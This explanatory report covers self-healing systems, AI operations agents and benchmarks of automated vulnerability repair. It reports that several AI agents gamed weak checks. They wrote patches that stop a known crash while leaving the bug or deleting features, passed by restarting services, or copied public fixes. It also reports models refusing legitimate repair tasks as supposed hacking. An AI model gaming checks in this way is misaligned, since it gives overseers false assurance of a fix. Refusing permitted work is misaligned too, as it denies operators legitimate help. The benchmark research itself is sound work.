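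Mutt's case shows why this can work. Converting certain folder names produced text too long for the memory Mutt had set aside. Because the extra writes were discarded, Mutt requested a folder with a shortened name from the mail server. The server returned an error because no such folder existed, Mutt displayed an ordinary error message, and the user could carry on with other mail. Existing code caught the bad value before it affected much else. Errors in servers often stay contained in this way because servers handle each request more or less separately.

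In a program that calculates a drug dose or a bank balance, a single invented number could pass through thousands of later calculations and produce a believable answer, with no crash to alert anyone. By the definitions used for faults and failures, the method prevents a visible failure by accepting a possible error. Critics also worry that developers will have less reason to fix bugs that no longer crash anything. Rinard replied that many users need acceptable service more than perfect service, and that stopping also does harm. Neither side can settle the matter in general, because it depends on whether a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

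In 2014 Fan Long, Stelios Sidiroglou-Douskos and Rinard tested a related method on 18 errors in programs such as Wireshark and LibreOffice, where the program had divided by zero or followed an empty memory reference. The programs continued acceptably after 17 of the errors, but the researchers judged that they would produce results equivalent to those of the properly patched program on all inputs in only 11 of the 18 cases.

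### AI agents as operators

All these mechanisms apply a fix that someone chose in advance. An AI agent can investigate an outage and choose from many possible repairs, so it might fix faults that a restart doesn't. Benchmarks test such agents on deliberately broken services, mostly running on Kubernetes.

Microsoft Research's AIOpsLab, which *RIVA* (2026) uses for its experiments, sets separate tasks for detecting an incident, locating it, finding its root cause and repairing it. IBM's ITBench also tests diagnosis and repair. Both benchmarks use quite weak checks of whether a repair worked. According to *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), AIOpsLab accepts a repair if every service is running afterwards, and ITBench accepts one if the alert clears. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a program that blindly restarts everything in a loop can pass 8 of ITBench's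 18 repair problems without removing the defect.

Clark and colleagues' benchmark, SREGym, has 90 problems, including hardware faults and cases with several faults at once. It can also add harmless disturbances, such as an unrelated component that crashes and recovers. The agent first submits a written diagnosis, which a language model grades against a checklist. The agent then attempts a repair, and a program checks that the fault is gone and the service is healthy.

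Fu and colleagues' Incident-Arena is stricter about repairs. It has only 20 tasks, but they use a real online shop, a real business-management program and a detailed imitation of the messaging service Slack. Agents have an hour, after which the benchmark sends new traffic to the service for three minutes and either restarts the repaired part or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds. A repair fails if it damages protected data or changes anything outside the permitted area, so an agent cannot pass by deleting customers' orders to clear a blocked queue.

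Two other benchmarks test diagnosis alone. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) uses 59 recorded incidents from IBM's collection. An agent scores zero if it misses any root cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of its answers that are right, so naming two real causes and one false one scores 67 per cent. *ORCA-Bench*, by Gong, Choi and colleagues, has 1,079 tasks based on an online shop with 19 services. Some tasks begin with a report as vague as "users are reporting site issues".

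| Benchmark | Best diagnosis | Best repair |
|---|---|---|
| 34 AIOpsLab and ITBench problems, rerun in SREGym | 76.5% | 83.3% |
| SREGym, all 90 problems | 72.6% | 78.5% |
| ITBench-AA | 56.2% | Not tested |
| ORCA-bench, medium difficulty | 25.3% | Not tested |
| ORCA-bench, vague reports | 10% | Not tested |
| Incident-Arena | Not graded | 64.3% |

The scores are not directly comparable because the benchmarks use different grading methods and tested different models. Clark and colleagues' results are for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, which newer models have overtaken. The best score on ITBench-AA rose from 47 per cent in May to 56.2 per cent by late November, according to the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. Traversal, which summarises ORCA-bench's results, sells diagnostic agents, so it benefits if general-purpose models look inadequate.

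In SREGym, agents often repaired a service without correctly diagnosing the failure. In runs without added disturbances, the coding agent Claude Code diagnosed 72.6 per cent of failures and repaired 75.6 per cent, but did both in only 60.7 per cent of runs. About a fifth of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Agents sometimes recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy, and sometimes tried repairs until one worked. Stratus, an agent that rolls back a failed repair before trying another, had the highest repair rate at 78.5 per cent.

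Even after a correct diagnosis, repairs in SREGym succeeded only 68 to 89 per cent of the time. Fu and colleagues cite the R2Act study, in which 39.5 to 62 per cent of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. They also cite DBA-Bench, a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of problems and the best automated system safely repaired 17.9 per cent.

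Disturbances mostly hurt diagnosis. When Clark and colleagues added them, Claude Code's diagnosis rate dropped by ten points, while its repair rate barely changed. All the agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they found, and some dismissed evidence of the real cause because it did not fit. They did worst on faults below the application. When a disk intermittently failed to return data, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error-handling code in every run and never proposed checking the disk.

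Detection gets the least attention. Most of the benchmarks start after something has gone wrong, so the agent does not have to decide whether to act. Of the 13 benchmarks that Fu and colleagues compare, only ORCA-bench fully includes cases where the agent should change nothing, and AIOpsLab partly does. An agent that always finds something to repair could therefore score well on most of these tests but disrupt healthy services in practice, where monitoring systems produce many false alarms.

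An agent may also refuse to act. Some models' safeguards misclassified Incident-Arena's repair tasks as hacking. Retrying usually worked, but Fu and colleagues counted a task as failed after three unsuccessful retries.

### Results from live services

The best production evidence is for AI that advises people. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, reports that Google randomly gave some of its engineers an AI-generated hypothesis about an incident's cause, which reduced the average time to bring incidents under control by 10 per cent. Automatically assembled dashboards of relevant evidence cut the time by about 44 per cent for the incidents they support, though Google does not say whether that figure comes from a randomised test. For a service that fails every 1,000 hours and takes an hour to repair, a 10 per cent cut in repair time would raise availability from 99.90 to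 99.91 per cent, and a 44 per cent cut to 99.94 per cent.

Google's AI Operator investigates alerts, selects a remedy and, for minor incidents, carries it out without approval. It then waits to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it doesn't. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it has run on thousands of incidents but give no success rate. A cleared alert doesn't prove that the fault is fixed, because in ITBench a restart loop can clear an alert without fixing anything.

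AWS says in its marketing that the audiobook company Audible resolves incidents in a median of 8.5 minutes with AWS DevOps Agent, and faster than people alone in 81 per cent of cases, but it does not describe a controlled comparison. Zhao and colleagues looked for stronger evidence on 22 systems that use language models to run services. Fourteen only advised people, six could investigate but not make changes, and two could make changes within tight restrictions. Neither of the two had a controlled test in production that measured whether services recovered better.

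### Recovery for AI agents themselves

An AI agent can also fail, because the outside tools it depends on, such as search engines and databases, may time out or return incomplete or outdated data. The *orchestrator*, the software that coordinates the model and its tools, usually responds by repeating the failed call or starting again with a new plan.

Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, tested a more selective approach that closely resembles the MAPE-K loop. Their orchestrator classifies each failure and chooses a matching remedy. It waits and retries after a timeout, corrects a badly formed request, replaces outdated data, and consults another source when two disagree. It then checks the result, and stops or asks for help after a fixed number of attempts.

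The self-healing orchestrator was tested on 100 artificial tasks with simulated tools and faults injected at six rates. It completed 98.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 94.5 per cent for retries alone and 93.8 per cent for full replanning. A version with no recovery failed whenever a fault occurred but still completed 70.1 per cent, so most runs probably involved no fault. The differences were larger at the two highest fault rates, where self-healing completed 97.3 per cent and retries 86.7 per cent.

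A separate test gave each method the same number of recovery attempts:

| Method | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-healing | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Full replanning | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Retries alone | 85.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

Choosing the right remedy mainly reduces the number of attempts needed. Plain retries do almost as well when five attempts are allowed, so the extra step of choosing is most useful when each attempt is slow, expensive or risky. The advantage seems to come from the diagnosis. In another test, Suresh Babu and Agrawal removed the part that classifies failures, and the success rate fell from 99.3 to 95.7 per cent.

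They also made tools return believable wrong answers without any error signal, which is the danger critics see in failure-oblivious computing. The orchestrator caught all of these answers when it checked its results. Without the check, 17.6 per cent of its completed answers were wrong and undetected. However, the checker used the benchmark's own criteria for a correct answer, which a working system would seldom have.

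Suresh Babu and Agrawal wrote both the tasks and the recovery rules, so the faults may suit the remedies unusually well. In 90 runs with a real language model and simulated tools, all three methods completed every task. They did not test outside services, real users or faults that arose naturally. They also warn that purchases, account changes and messages need stricter rules than searches, including protection against duplicate actions and sometimes a person's approval.

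## Can a system repair its own code?

Restarts and rollbacks leave the fault in the program. Removing it means changing the code, which a programmer still had to do in Kephart and Chess's accounting example. AI agents can now do part of this work. When researchers in 2026 gave the best agents a program and an input that crashed it, the agents nearly always stopped the crash. In about three cases out of five, they also removed the cause without breaking anything else. They did worse in a study of six complicated vulnerabilities. A repair system can easily check whether a patch stops the crash, but not whether the patch is right.

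### From a crash to a patch

Automated program repair has four stages: locating the flaw, generating candidate patches, validating them and deploying one. Repair often starts with *fuzzing*, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until one makes it crash. That input is then used as a proof of concept to show that the vulnerability is real.

To locate the flaw, a repair program can start from the stack trace, a list of the functions that were active at the moment of the crash. It can also compare tests that pass with tests that fail. One common formula gives each line of code the score

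*F* / √(*T*(*F* + *P*)),

where *T* is the total number of failing tests, and *F* and *P* are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the line. Suppose the dropped digit makes two of the accounting program's ten tests fail. A line that runs in both failing tests and one passing test scores 2/√(2 × 3) = 0.82. A line that runs in all ten scores 2/√(2 × 10) = 0.45, so the repair program looks at it later. The score shows only where failures and code coincide. A line that merely handles the wrong number can score as high as the line that produced it.

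Most current systems generate candidate patches with a language model, while others use rules or trial and error. To pass validation, the patched program must at least compile and no longer fail on the proof-of-concept input. Most systems also run the project's existing tests. Deployment can mean altering a program in memory while it runs, but more often it means releasing a new version and waiting for users to install it.

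Validation matters so much because most candidates can be wrong. Let *c* be the share of candidates that are correct and *w* the share of wrong candidates that validation lets through. If validation never rejects a correct patch, the share of accepted patches that are correct is

*c* / (*c* + *w*(1 − *c*)).

Suppose a program tries small edits almost at random, and one in 1,000 is correct. If the tests accept every correct edit and one in 100 of the wrong ones, only 9 per cent of the accepted patches are correct. Intrusion detection has the same base-rate problem. A better generator produces a larger share of correct patches, and if half were correct, 99 per cent of the accepted patches would be. But that assumes the tests still accept only one in 100 wrong patches. A capable agent that knows how the tests work writes wrong patches that pass them, so that rate rises too.

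### ClearView and GenProg

ClearView, which Jeff Perkins, Martin Rinard and colleagues presented in 2009, patched Windows programs while they ran, without needing their source code. It used Daikon to learn invariants from normal runs. Separate monitors checked for signs of attack, such as a write past the end of a block of memory, and stopped the program when they detected one. ClearView then searched near the point of failure for invariants that the attack had broken.

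ClearView's patches enforced an invariant that had been violated. For example, if an index had never been negative, a patch might reset negative values to zero, skip the function call that used the index, or return early from the function. ClearView installed one candidate patch, checked whether the program survived the next attack, and switched to another if it didn't.

In a test, a hostile team attacked the Firefox browser with ten exploits. ClearView blocked all ten and produced patches that kept Firefox running through seven of them. The attackers also tried to make it install a harmful patch and failed. With different settings, ClearView later patched nine of the ten. A patch can keep a program running through an attack without being correct, however. Zichao Qi, Fan Long, Sara Achour and Rinard re-examined the nine patches in 2015 and judged that at least four were correct.

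GenProg, also from 2009, came from a group that included Stephanie Forrest, who had earlier profiled programs by their system calls. It evolved repairs by deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the same program. It scored each variant by the tests it passed, with extra weight for tests the original program had failed, then combined and mutated the best variants until one passed every test. In 2012 the group reported fixing 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs, at about $8 each.

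Qi and colleagues rechecked those patches. They found that only 18 of the 105 bugs had a GenProg patch that actually passed all the tests, and only two had a correct one. Some of the original test scripts checked whether the program ended normally but didn't check its output, so a program that did nothing could pass. Most of the patches amounted to deleting a feature. Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

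The same year, Edward Smith and colleagues described such patches as *overfitted*, meaning that they pass the tests used to select them but fail others. Researchers still face this problem, and *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) traces it from these early systems to today's coding agents.

Language models eventually produced much better candidate fixes. Meta (2025) cites an early Google system that fixed only 15 per cent of the fuzzing crashes in Google's collection.

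### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested the whole process, from finding a vulnerability to patching it. Its predecessor, the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, had programs attack and defend specially written software, but the new contest used real open-source projects in C and Java. In the final, in August 2025, systems from seven teams ran for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities and written most of them by hand so that the fixes could not be in any model's training data. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, and none used up either budget.

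Teams earned three to six points for a patch and one or two for a proof-of-concept input. Late submissions earned less, and a team lost points if too many of its submissions were wrong. By DARPA's count, the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task. Tasks included finding flaws, and some attempts failed, so this figure is not the cost of a correct patch.

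In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the final using the teams' code, the competition database and discussions with the organisers and all the finalists. They report that the systems also found 25 vulnerabilities nobody had planted, and patched 12 of them.

All seven systems repaired code in much the same way. They generated a patch, compiled the program, reran the crashing input and, in six cases, ran the project's tests. When a patch failed, they tried again. The winner, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, had eight different patching agents and stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed. The differences in accuracy were large:

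| Team | Points for patches | Share of submitted patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 171.0 | 83.8% |
| Theori | 101.6 | 31.7% |
| Trail of Bits | 100.9 | 79.2% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 68.8 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 54.3 | 100% |

Theori and Fuzzing Brain lost accuracy mostly through bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, which probably helped its accuracy, but it also submitted fewer patches.

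Zhang and colleagues then gave the same vulnerabilities to two simpler agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and a basic patching agent taken from Atlantis, using models from the time of the competition. Two experts read every patch that passed the automatic checks and found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38 per cent) and 26 of the basic agent's 57 (46 per cent) were wrong. The figure for the competition's two top-scoring teams was 16 to 21 per cent.

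The experts gave examples of problems the checks missed. Agents often handled an infinite loop by limiting the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but gave pixels at the edges the wrong colours. Another removed a call that released memory, which caused a memory leak. Every system failed on seven of the planted Java vulnerabilities. Four of those were infinite loops, which leave little evidence of where the problem started.

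Three of the seven repair systems largely stopped working during the final. Two probably failed because a challenge based on Wireshark, a network analysis program, needed about a terabyte of disk space. The third ran out of memory on the machine that scheduled its work and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a system using only standard techniques would have finished in the top three if it had applied them reliably.

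### Stopping a crash without fixing the bug

By 2026 agents scored almost perfectly on some tests of vulnerability repair. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3 per cent of SEC-bench, a set of 300 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked how far such scores reflected real repairs.

Three leading agents appeared to have memorised some of their patches. The fixes for these vulnerabilities were public, and about a quarter of the agents' patches were nearly identical to them. Many other patches dealt only with the symptom. In 92 of the tasks, the developers had fixed the vulnerability in a function that did not appear in the stack trace. In 64 per cent of those cases, Codex changed a function in the trace instead, and its patch still passed.

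The vulnerability CVE-2022-1276 in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, shows how this happens. Mruby has a compiler, which translates a program into simple instructions, and a virtual machine, which carries them out. Both follow a convention for function calls. The compiler passes up to 14 arguments one by one, but packs 15 or more into a list.

One kind of assignment adds two hidden arguments, so the compiler should start packing arguments into a list when the programmer has written 13. Because of a wrong constant, it started at 14. With exactly 13, the compiler passed 15 separate arguments, but in the virtual machine a count of 15 means that the arguments are in a list. The virtual machine therefore treated the first argument as the address of a list and read memory it should not have accessed.

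The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent left the compiler unchanged and instead added a check in the virtual machine, where the crash occurred, that the first argument was a list. The patch passed because the proof-of-concept input no longer crashed mruby.

The fault was still there, and other routines in the virtual machine read arguments in the same way but lacked the new check. A similar assignment to an array, for example, still read the wrong memory. Worse, if the first argument happened to be a genuine list, the check succeeded and the virtual machine treated the contents of that list as the whole set of arguments. The program then computed a wrong answer without reporting an error, whereas before the patch it had visibly crashed.

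Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to catch such patches. It has 213 tasks from 32 projects, and the correct fix for each task lies outside the stack trace. To counter memorisation, they moved each old vulnerability into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, for example by renaming variables and restructuring conditions. They also wrote a reference fix for each task by hand.

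A task counts as solved only if the patch passes both a security check and a check of normal behaviour. In the security check, fuzzing tools generate variations on the crashing input, and the patched program must not crash on any of them. In the behaviour check, the patched program must give the same output as the reference version on harmless inputs, without new memory errors, and pass the project's own tests.

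| Agent | Survives the original input | Survives related inputs | Keeps normal behaviour | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

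These figures give a value for *w*. Codex failed to solve 40.8 per cent of the tasks, but on 38.0 per cent of all tasks it produced a wrong patch that survived the original input. The usual check therefore let through 93 per cent of its failures (38.0/40.8). Adding the related inputs, which takes perhaps twenty minutes of fuzzing, cuts that to 55 per cent. This is a big improvement, but more than one in four accepted patches is still wrong.

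About half of the Codex patches that stopped the crash but failed later checks guarded only the spot where the program crashed and left other routes to the bug open. Another agent's failed patch to nDPI, a network analysis library, prevented an overflow by deleting the code that extracts information about encrypted connections. GenProg's patches also tended to delete features.

Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task only increased Codex's score from 59.2 to 61.5 per cent. At the standard limit, 67 of the tasks were not solved by any agent. The three systems from the AI Cyber Challenge did worse than general-purpose agents, even with current models. Shen and colleagues partly blame designs that compensated for weaker models by making them follow fixed steps.

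Even the stricter validation passes some incomplete fixes. Shen and colleagues read the patches that had passed it and found that about 7 per cent of those from Codex and Atlantis left part of the cause in place.

### What the maintainers meant

A program may behave differently after a patch and still be correct, so someone has to decide which behaviour is right. PatchBench relies on its reference fixes to decide this. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (Northwestern University, 2026) used the tests that maintainers often add when they fix a bug, which check for the behaviour they want. They collected 112 old bugs from 84 projects and ran these tests on patches from AI agents.

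One bug was in PHP's range() function, which returns a sequence of values between two limits. Calling it with the number 9.9 and an empty array crashed PHP. A patch that rejects any call mixing numbers with other types stops the crash and passes all of PHP's older tests. But it fails the maintainers' new test, because PHP is meant to accept some mixtures, such as the number 9.9 and the text "0", and the test checks for the right answer in that case.

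Across the 112 bugs, three generations of Claude models gave these results:

| Model | Stops the crash | Passes older tests | Passes the maintainers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Even with Opus 4.7, about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed the new tests. The older tests hardly distinguished good patches from bad ones, yet they are the only tests an automatic repair system has when a new bug appears. The new tests may sometimes be too strict, because a sound patch could fail by handling an invalid input differently from the maintainers' fix. The 60.7 per cent is therefore better read as agreement with the maintainers than as an exact measure of correctness.

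Le and colleagues also show how much a score depends on the set-up. Telling the agent how to build and test a project raised the share of C and C++ crashes it stopped from 72 to 92 per cent. Giving it a readable program that triggered the bug raised the figure for the Go language from 69.4 to 95.2 per cent. Both changes had much less effect on results in the maintainers' tests.

Some agents found existing fixes. One fetched the official fix from the web, and another copied an earlier fix for a related bug almost line by line from the project's history. Set-up errors also worked against agents. In one case, an agent wrote a correct patch, but the grading program recorded a failure because a test the agent had added clashed with the maintainers' test file. Problems of that kind affected up to 32 per cent of cases in a single run. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading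 problem*, notes that the researchers reviewed five existing benchmarks for AI agents and that each failed to prevent at least one of these problems.

### Finding the flaw as well as fixing it

In both of those tests, the agent knew a particular bug existed. A system that looks after its own code would usually have to find the bug first. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) tested this on newer models in *CWE-bench*. They inserted new vulnerabilities into 250 copies of real open-source projects in eight languages. They told the agent what the software was for and what kinds of attacker it faced, but not what was wrong, where, or in how many places.

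Agents had an hour and no internet access. To succeed, the patched program had to block prepared exploits for all the inserted flaws and still pass tests of its normal functions. Each agent tried every task four times.

| Agent's model | Passed, average attempt | Passed at least once in four | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
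| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |

The DeepSeek model costs four cents an attempt, so a company could run it on every change to its code. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that automated vulnerability repair is becoming practical.

If attempts succeeded independently, an agent with a 67.1 per cent success rate would solve 98.8 per cent of tasks at least once in four attempts (1 − 0.329⁴). Opus 5.5 solved 79.2 per cent and failed all four attempts on the other 52 tasks. The top three models failed on somewhat different tasks, and together they solved 226 of the 250, compared with 198 for the best one alone. But a system benefits from extra attempts only if it can recognise a successful one, and outside a benchmark it has no prepared exploits to test them with.

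### The dispute over FLAWED

The lowest scores of 2026 came from a study by 1Password, which makes password managers. In August its new research group published *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet). The acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". The group chose six serious vulnerabilities that had become public only that spring, in software including the Linux kernel and Google Chrome. Fixing each one required changes in several places.

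1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports on 6,480 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch vulnerabilities. Some instructions deliberately included a wrong explanation of the bug or a wrong suggestion for fixing it, as a hurried developer's might. Excluding 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked up the real fix left 6,080 patches. Of these, 26.0 per cent were clean fixes, and another 20.1 per cent removed the vulnerability but wrongly changed something else. The other 53.9 per cent left the vulnerability in place, added a new one, or both.

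Critics objected first that the two models that wrote the patches also graded them, each marking its own work and the other's. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, cites the paper's own finding that these grades matched human judgement only 65.9 per cent of the time. The Linux kernel's official fix had contained an error, which the maintainers soon corrected. According to the post, 248 of the AI patches repeated that error, and the graders flagged it in 24 of them.

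Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* summarises a review in which Trail of Bits, a security company, criticised the test conditions. Trail of Bits objected that some instructions told agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that the models ran at default settings instead of the highest available. By its count, 86 per cent of 3,067 patches blocked the exploit supplied with the task, though it acknowledged that this is far too generous a measure of repair. The company also had a stake in the dispute, since it was OpenAI's partner in a patching project that the paper under review criticised. Hussain (2026), a former Trail of Bits employee, added in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that the paper contained arithmetic errors and ignored earlier research, and called for a correction or retraction.

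Misleading instructions would make the models look worse than they are, and graders that overlook a known kernel bug make them look better, so the 26 per cent estimate for these six vulnerabilities could be too high or too low. The study also had no comparable figure for human programmers.

1Password revised the work on 26 October. It kept the headline figure but now stresses that the vulnerabilities were complex and new, and concedes that the chosen constraints may have limited the agents. The revised post gives a clean-fix rate of 31 per cent with carefully checked guidance and 15 per cent with wrong guidance. The flyingpenguin post quotes 65.0 per cent for correct guidance from the August paper, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In both versions, wrong guidance does serious harm. This matters for self-repair because a patching agent may accept a wrong automatic diagnosis.

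In a response that 1Password published, Anthropic said that generating patches had outpaced verifying them. It recommended checking patches by running the software instead of reading the code, and keeping human experts as the final reviewers for now.

### Why the scores differ

The studies disagree less than a reader would think from their headline figures. In the three studies that allow the comparison, it is much easier to produce a repair that stops the known attack than one that passes the strictest check.

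| Study | Model | What the agent had to go on | Stops the known attack | Passes the strictest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | Crashing input and crash report | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Le and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | Bug report and build instructions | 90.2% | 60.7% |
| CWE-bench | Claude Opus 5.5 | The code and a description of likely attackers | Not reported | 67.1% |
| FLAWED | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Guidance of mixed accuracy | 86% (Trail of Bits' count) | 26.0% |

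Differences between models explain little of the gap between FLAWED and the rest. Claude Opus 4.8, one of FLAWED's two models, solved 56.8 per cent of PatchBench, and it ran at a higher effort setting in FLAWED. The choice of bugs and the misleading instructions are more likely causes. FLAWED also covered only six vulnerabilities, and 1Password says results varied widely among them.

CWE-bench's higher score is more surprising, because its agents had to find the flaws themselves. Its models are newer, which probably accounts for some of the difference. PatchBench also selected bugs whose causes lie far from their symptoms, whereas an agent reading through a whole project for security problems has no crash to distract it. PatchBench then compares the patched program's output on thousands of harmless inputs with that of a correct version, which lowered its agents' scores by 8.1 points on average.

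A system repairing its own code in service could not run most of these stricter checks, because it would have no reference fix and the maintainers would not yet have written a test for the new bug. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the faulty one on harmless inputs. This would catch a patch that deletes a feature, but it would also flag a correct patch that changes behaviour that was wrong before, as the compiler fix in mruby did. The system could also fuzz the patched program and reject any doubtful patch. Shellphish's record suggests that such caution can make accepted patches more reliable but leave more bugs unfixed.

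### Patches that maintainers accept

A maintainer's decision to adopt a patch is a more realistic test than a benchmark, but good records of such decisions are rare. In 2018, open-source developers accepted five patches from Repairnator, a research bot using an invented programmer's name, without knowing that a program had written them. Google DeepMind said in October 2025 that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Company researchers reviewed each fix before submitting it.

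Larger efforts have begun since. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed patches and 51 bug reports across 19 projects in the first week of its work with OpenAI. Dozens of Trail of Bits engineers took part, so AI did not produce the patches alone, and the figures count submissions rather than acceptances. Calculating a proper success rate would require knowing how many patches maintainers rejected and whether the accepted ones still worked months later.

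Human review takes a lot of work. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that anyone who understands a complex vulnerability well enough to judge a patch could often have written the patch. This is less of a problem for simple bugs, which take only a line or two to fix. Wheeler considers AI especially good at these once someone has told it what to fix.

People also write faulty patches. The first fix in the Linux kernel was one example, and flyingpenguin describes another, in which the maintainers of the web server freenginx replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own, which let a remote user crash the server. While building PatchBench, Shen and colleagues had to discard some official security fixes by developers because the fixes did not remove the cause of the vulnerability. None of the four 2026 studies tested human programmers on the same tasks with the same checks, so they don't show whether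 an agent's patch is more likely to be wrong than a maintainer's first attempt.

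## Can a system defend itself against an adaptive attacker?

A repair also has to be in place before an attacker uses the flaw, and the attacker can adapt to the repair. Automatic defences can block many attacks and shorten others, but each depends on an assumption about how fast the attacker works or how much the attacker knows. AI is making some of those assumptions harder to satisfy.

### How an attacker differs from a fault

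Reliability calculations use frequencies. If one input in a million crashes a server and inputs arrive at random, the crash is rare, but an attacker who knows that input can send it every time. Several of Knight and Leveson's programs failed together on rare tests, and someone who knew one of those tests could likewise have reproduced the joint failure at will.

Attackers also learn from how a system responds. In 2004 Hovav Shacham and colleagues at Stanford tested a common protection that places a program's memory at a random location each time it starts. On the 32-bit machines of the time there were only 65,536 possible locations. The web server they attacked replaced each crashed process with a new one that used the same location, so every wrong guess eliminated one possibility. On average the attack took 216 seconds. Automatic restarts kept the service running, but they also gave the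 attacker unlimited attempts. (Current 64-bit machines have far more possible locations.)

Defensive software can itself contain vulnerabilities. In March 2004 the Witty worm spread through a flaw in a company's firewall products, so machines were vulnerable only because they ran those products. It infected about 12,000 machines, most of them within 45 minutes, and damaged the data on their disks.

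### Renewing copies faster than an attacker can break them

DARPA wanted systems that could regenerate, because an intrusion-tolerant service eventually runs out of sound replicas. Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov at MIT had already published a way to do this around 2000. Their system restores every replica to a clean state on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects an intrusion. It can survive any number of break-ins over its lifetime if fewer than a third of the replicas are compromised within any one short window.

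Renewal needs extra replicas because some are always out of service. Suppose a service has *n* replicas and must tolerate *f* compromised ones while *k* others are being restored. It can wait for only *n* − *f* − *k* replies to each operation, so the sets of replicas that reply to any two operations share at least *n* − 2*f* − 2*k* members. This overlap must be larger than *f* to include at least one uncompromised replica that processed both operations. The service therefore needs at least 3*f* + 2*k* + 1 replicas.

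The attacker's speed sets the other condition. Let *T* be the time it takes to renew every replica once, and *A* the time between successful break-ins. A compromised replica stays compromised for at most *T*, so the attacker can hold up to *T*/*A* replicas at once, rounded up. The service stays within its limit if *A* is at least *T*/*f*. These are the results if the service renews one replica at a time and each renewal takes ten minutes:

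| Compromised replicas tolerated | Replicas needed | Time to renew them all | Shortest safe time between break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 2 | 9 | 90 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 5 | 18 | 180 minutes | 36 minutes |

Extra replicas help less and less, because they also lengthen the cycle. The safe time never falls below 30 minutes, which is three times the length of one renewal, however many replicas the operator adds. Renewing each replica in one minute instead of ten divides every figure in the last column by ten.

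None of this helps if one exploit works on every replica. Renewal must also replace passwords and encryption keys, or an intruder can log back in with the stolen ones. The attacker must not be able to stop renewal, so Castro and Liskov used a hardware timer that the replica's software cannot switch off. Paulo Sousa and colleagues later pointed out that an attacker who can delay messages or slow a clock may be able to postpone renewals, so the schedule needs a protected source of time.

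Renewal can also make an attack unprofitable. If control of a server is worth $100 an hour to an attacker and each break-in costs $2,000, the attacker loses money whenever renewals come less than 20 hours apart. Marten van Dijk, Ronald Rivest and colleagues developed this idea in FlipIt, a mathematical game they published in 2012. The idea applies to attackers who want lasting control, such as those who rent out hijacked machines. It applies less well to an attacker who only wants to copy a database, which may take just a few minutes.

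### Copies that differ on purpose

Independent programmers and AI agents often make the same mistakes, so commissioning several versions of a program is an unreliable way to get different vulnerabilities. Automatic diversity starts from one program and changes details that matter to an attacker but not to users, such as where it keeps its data in memory.

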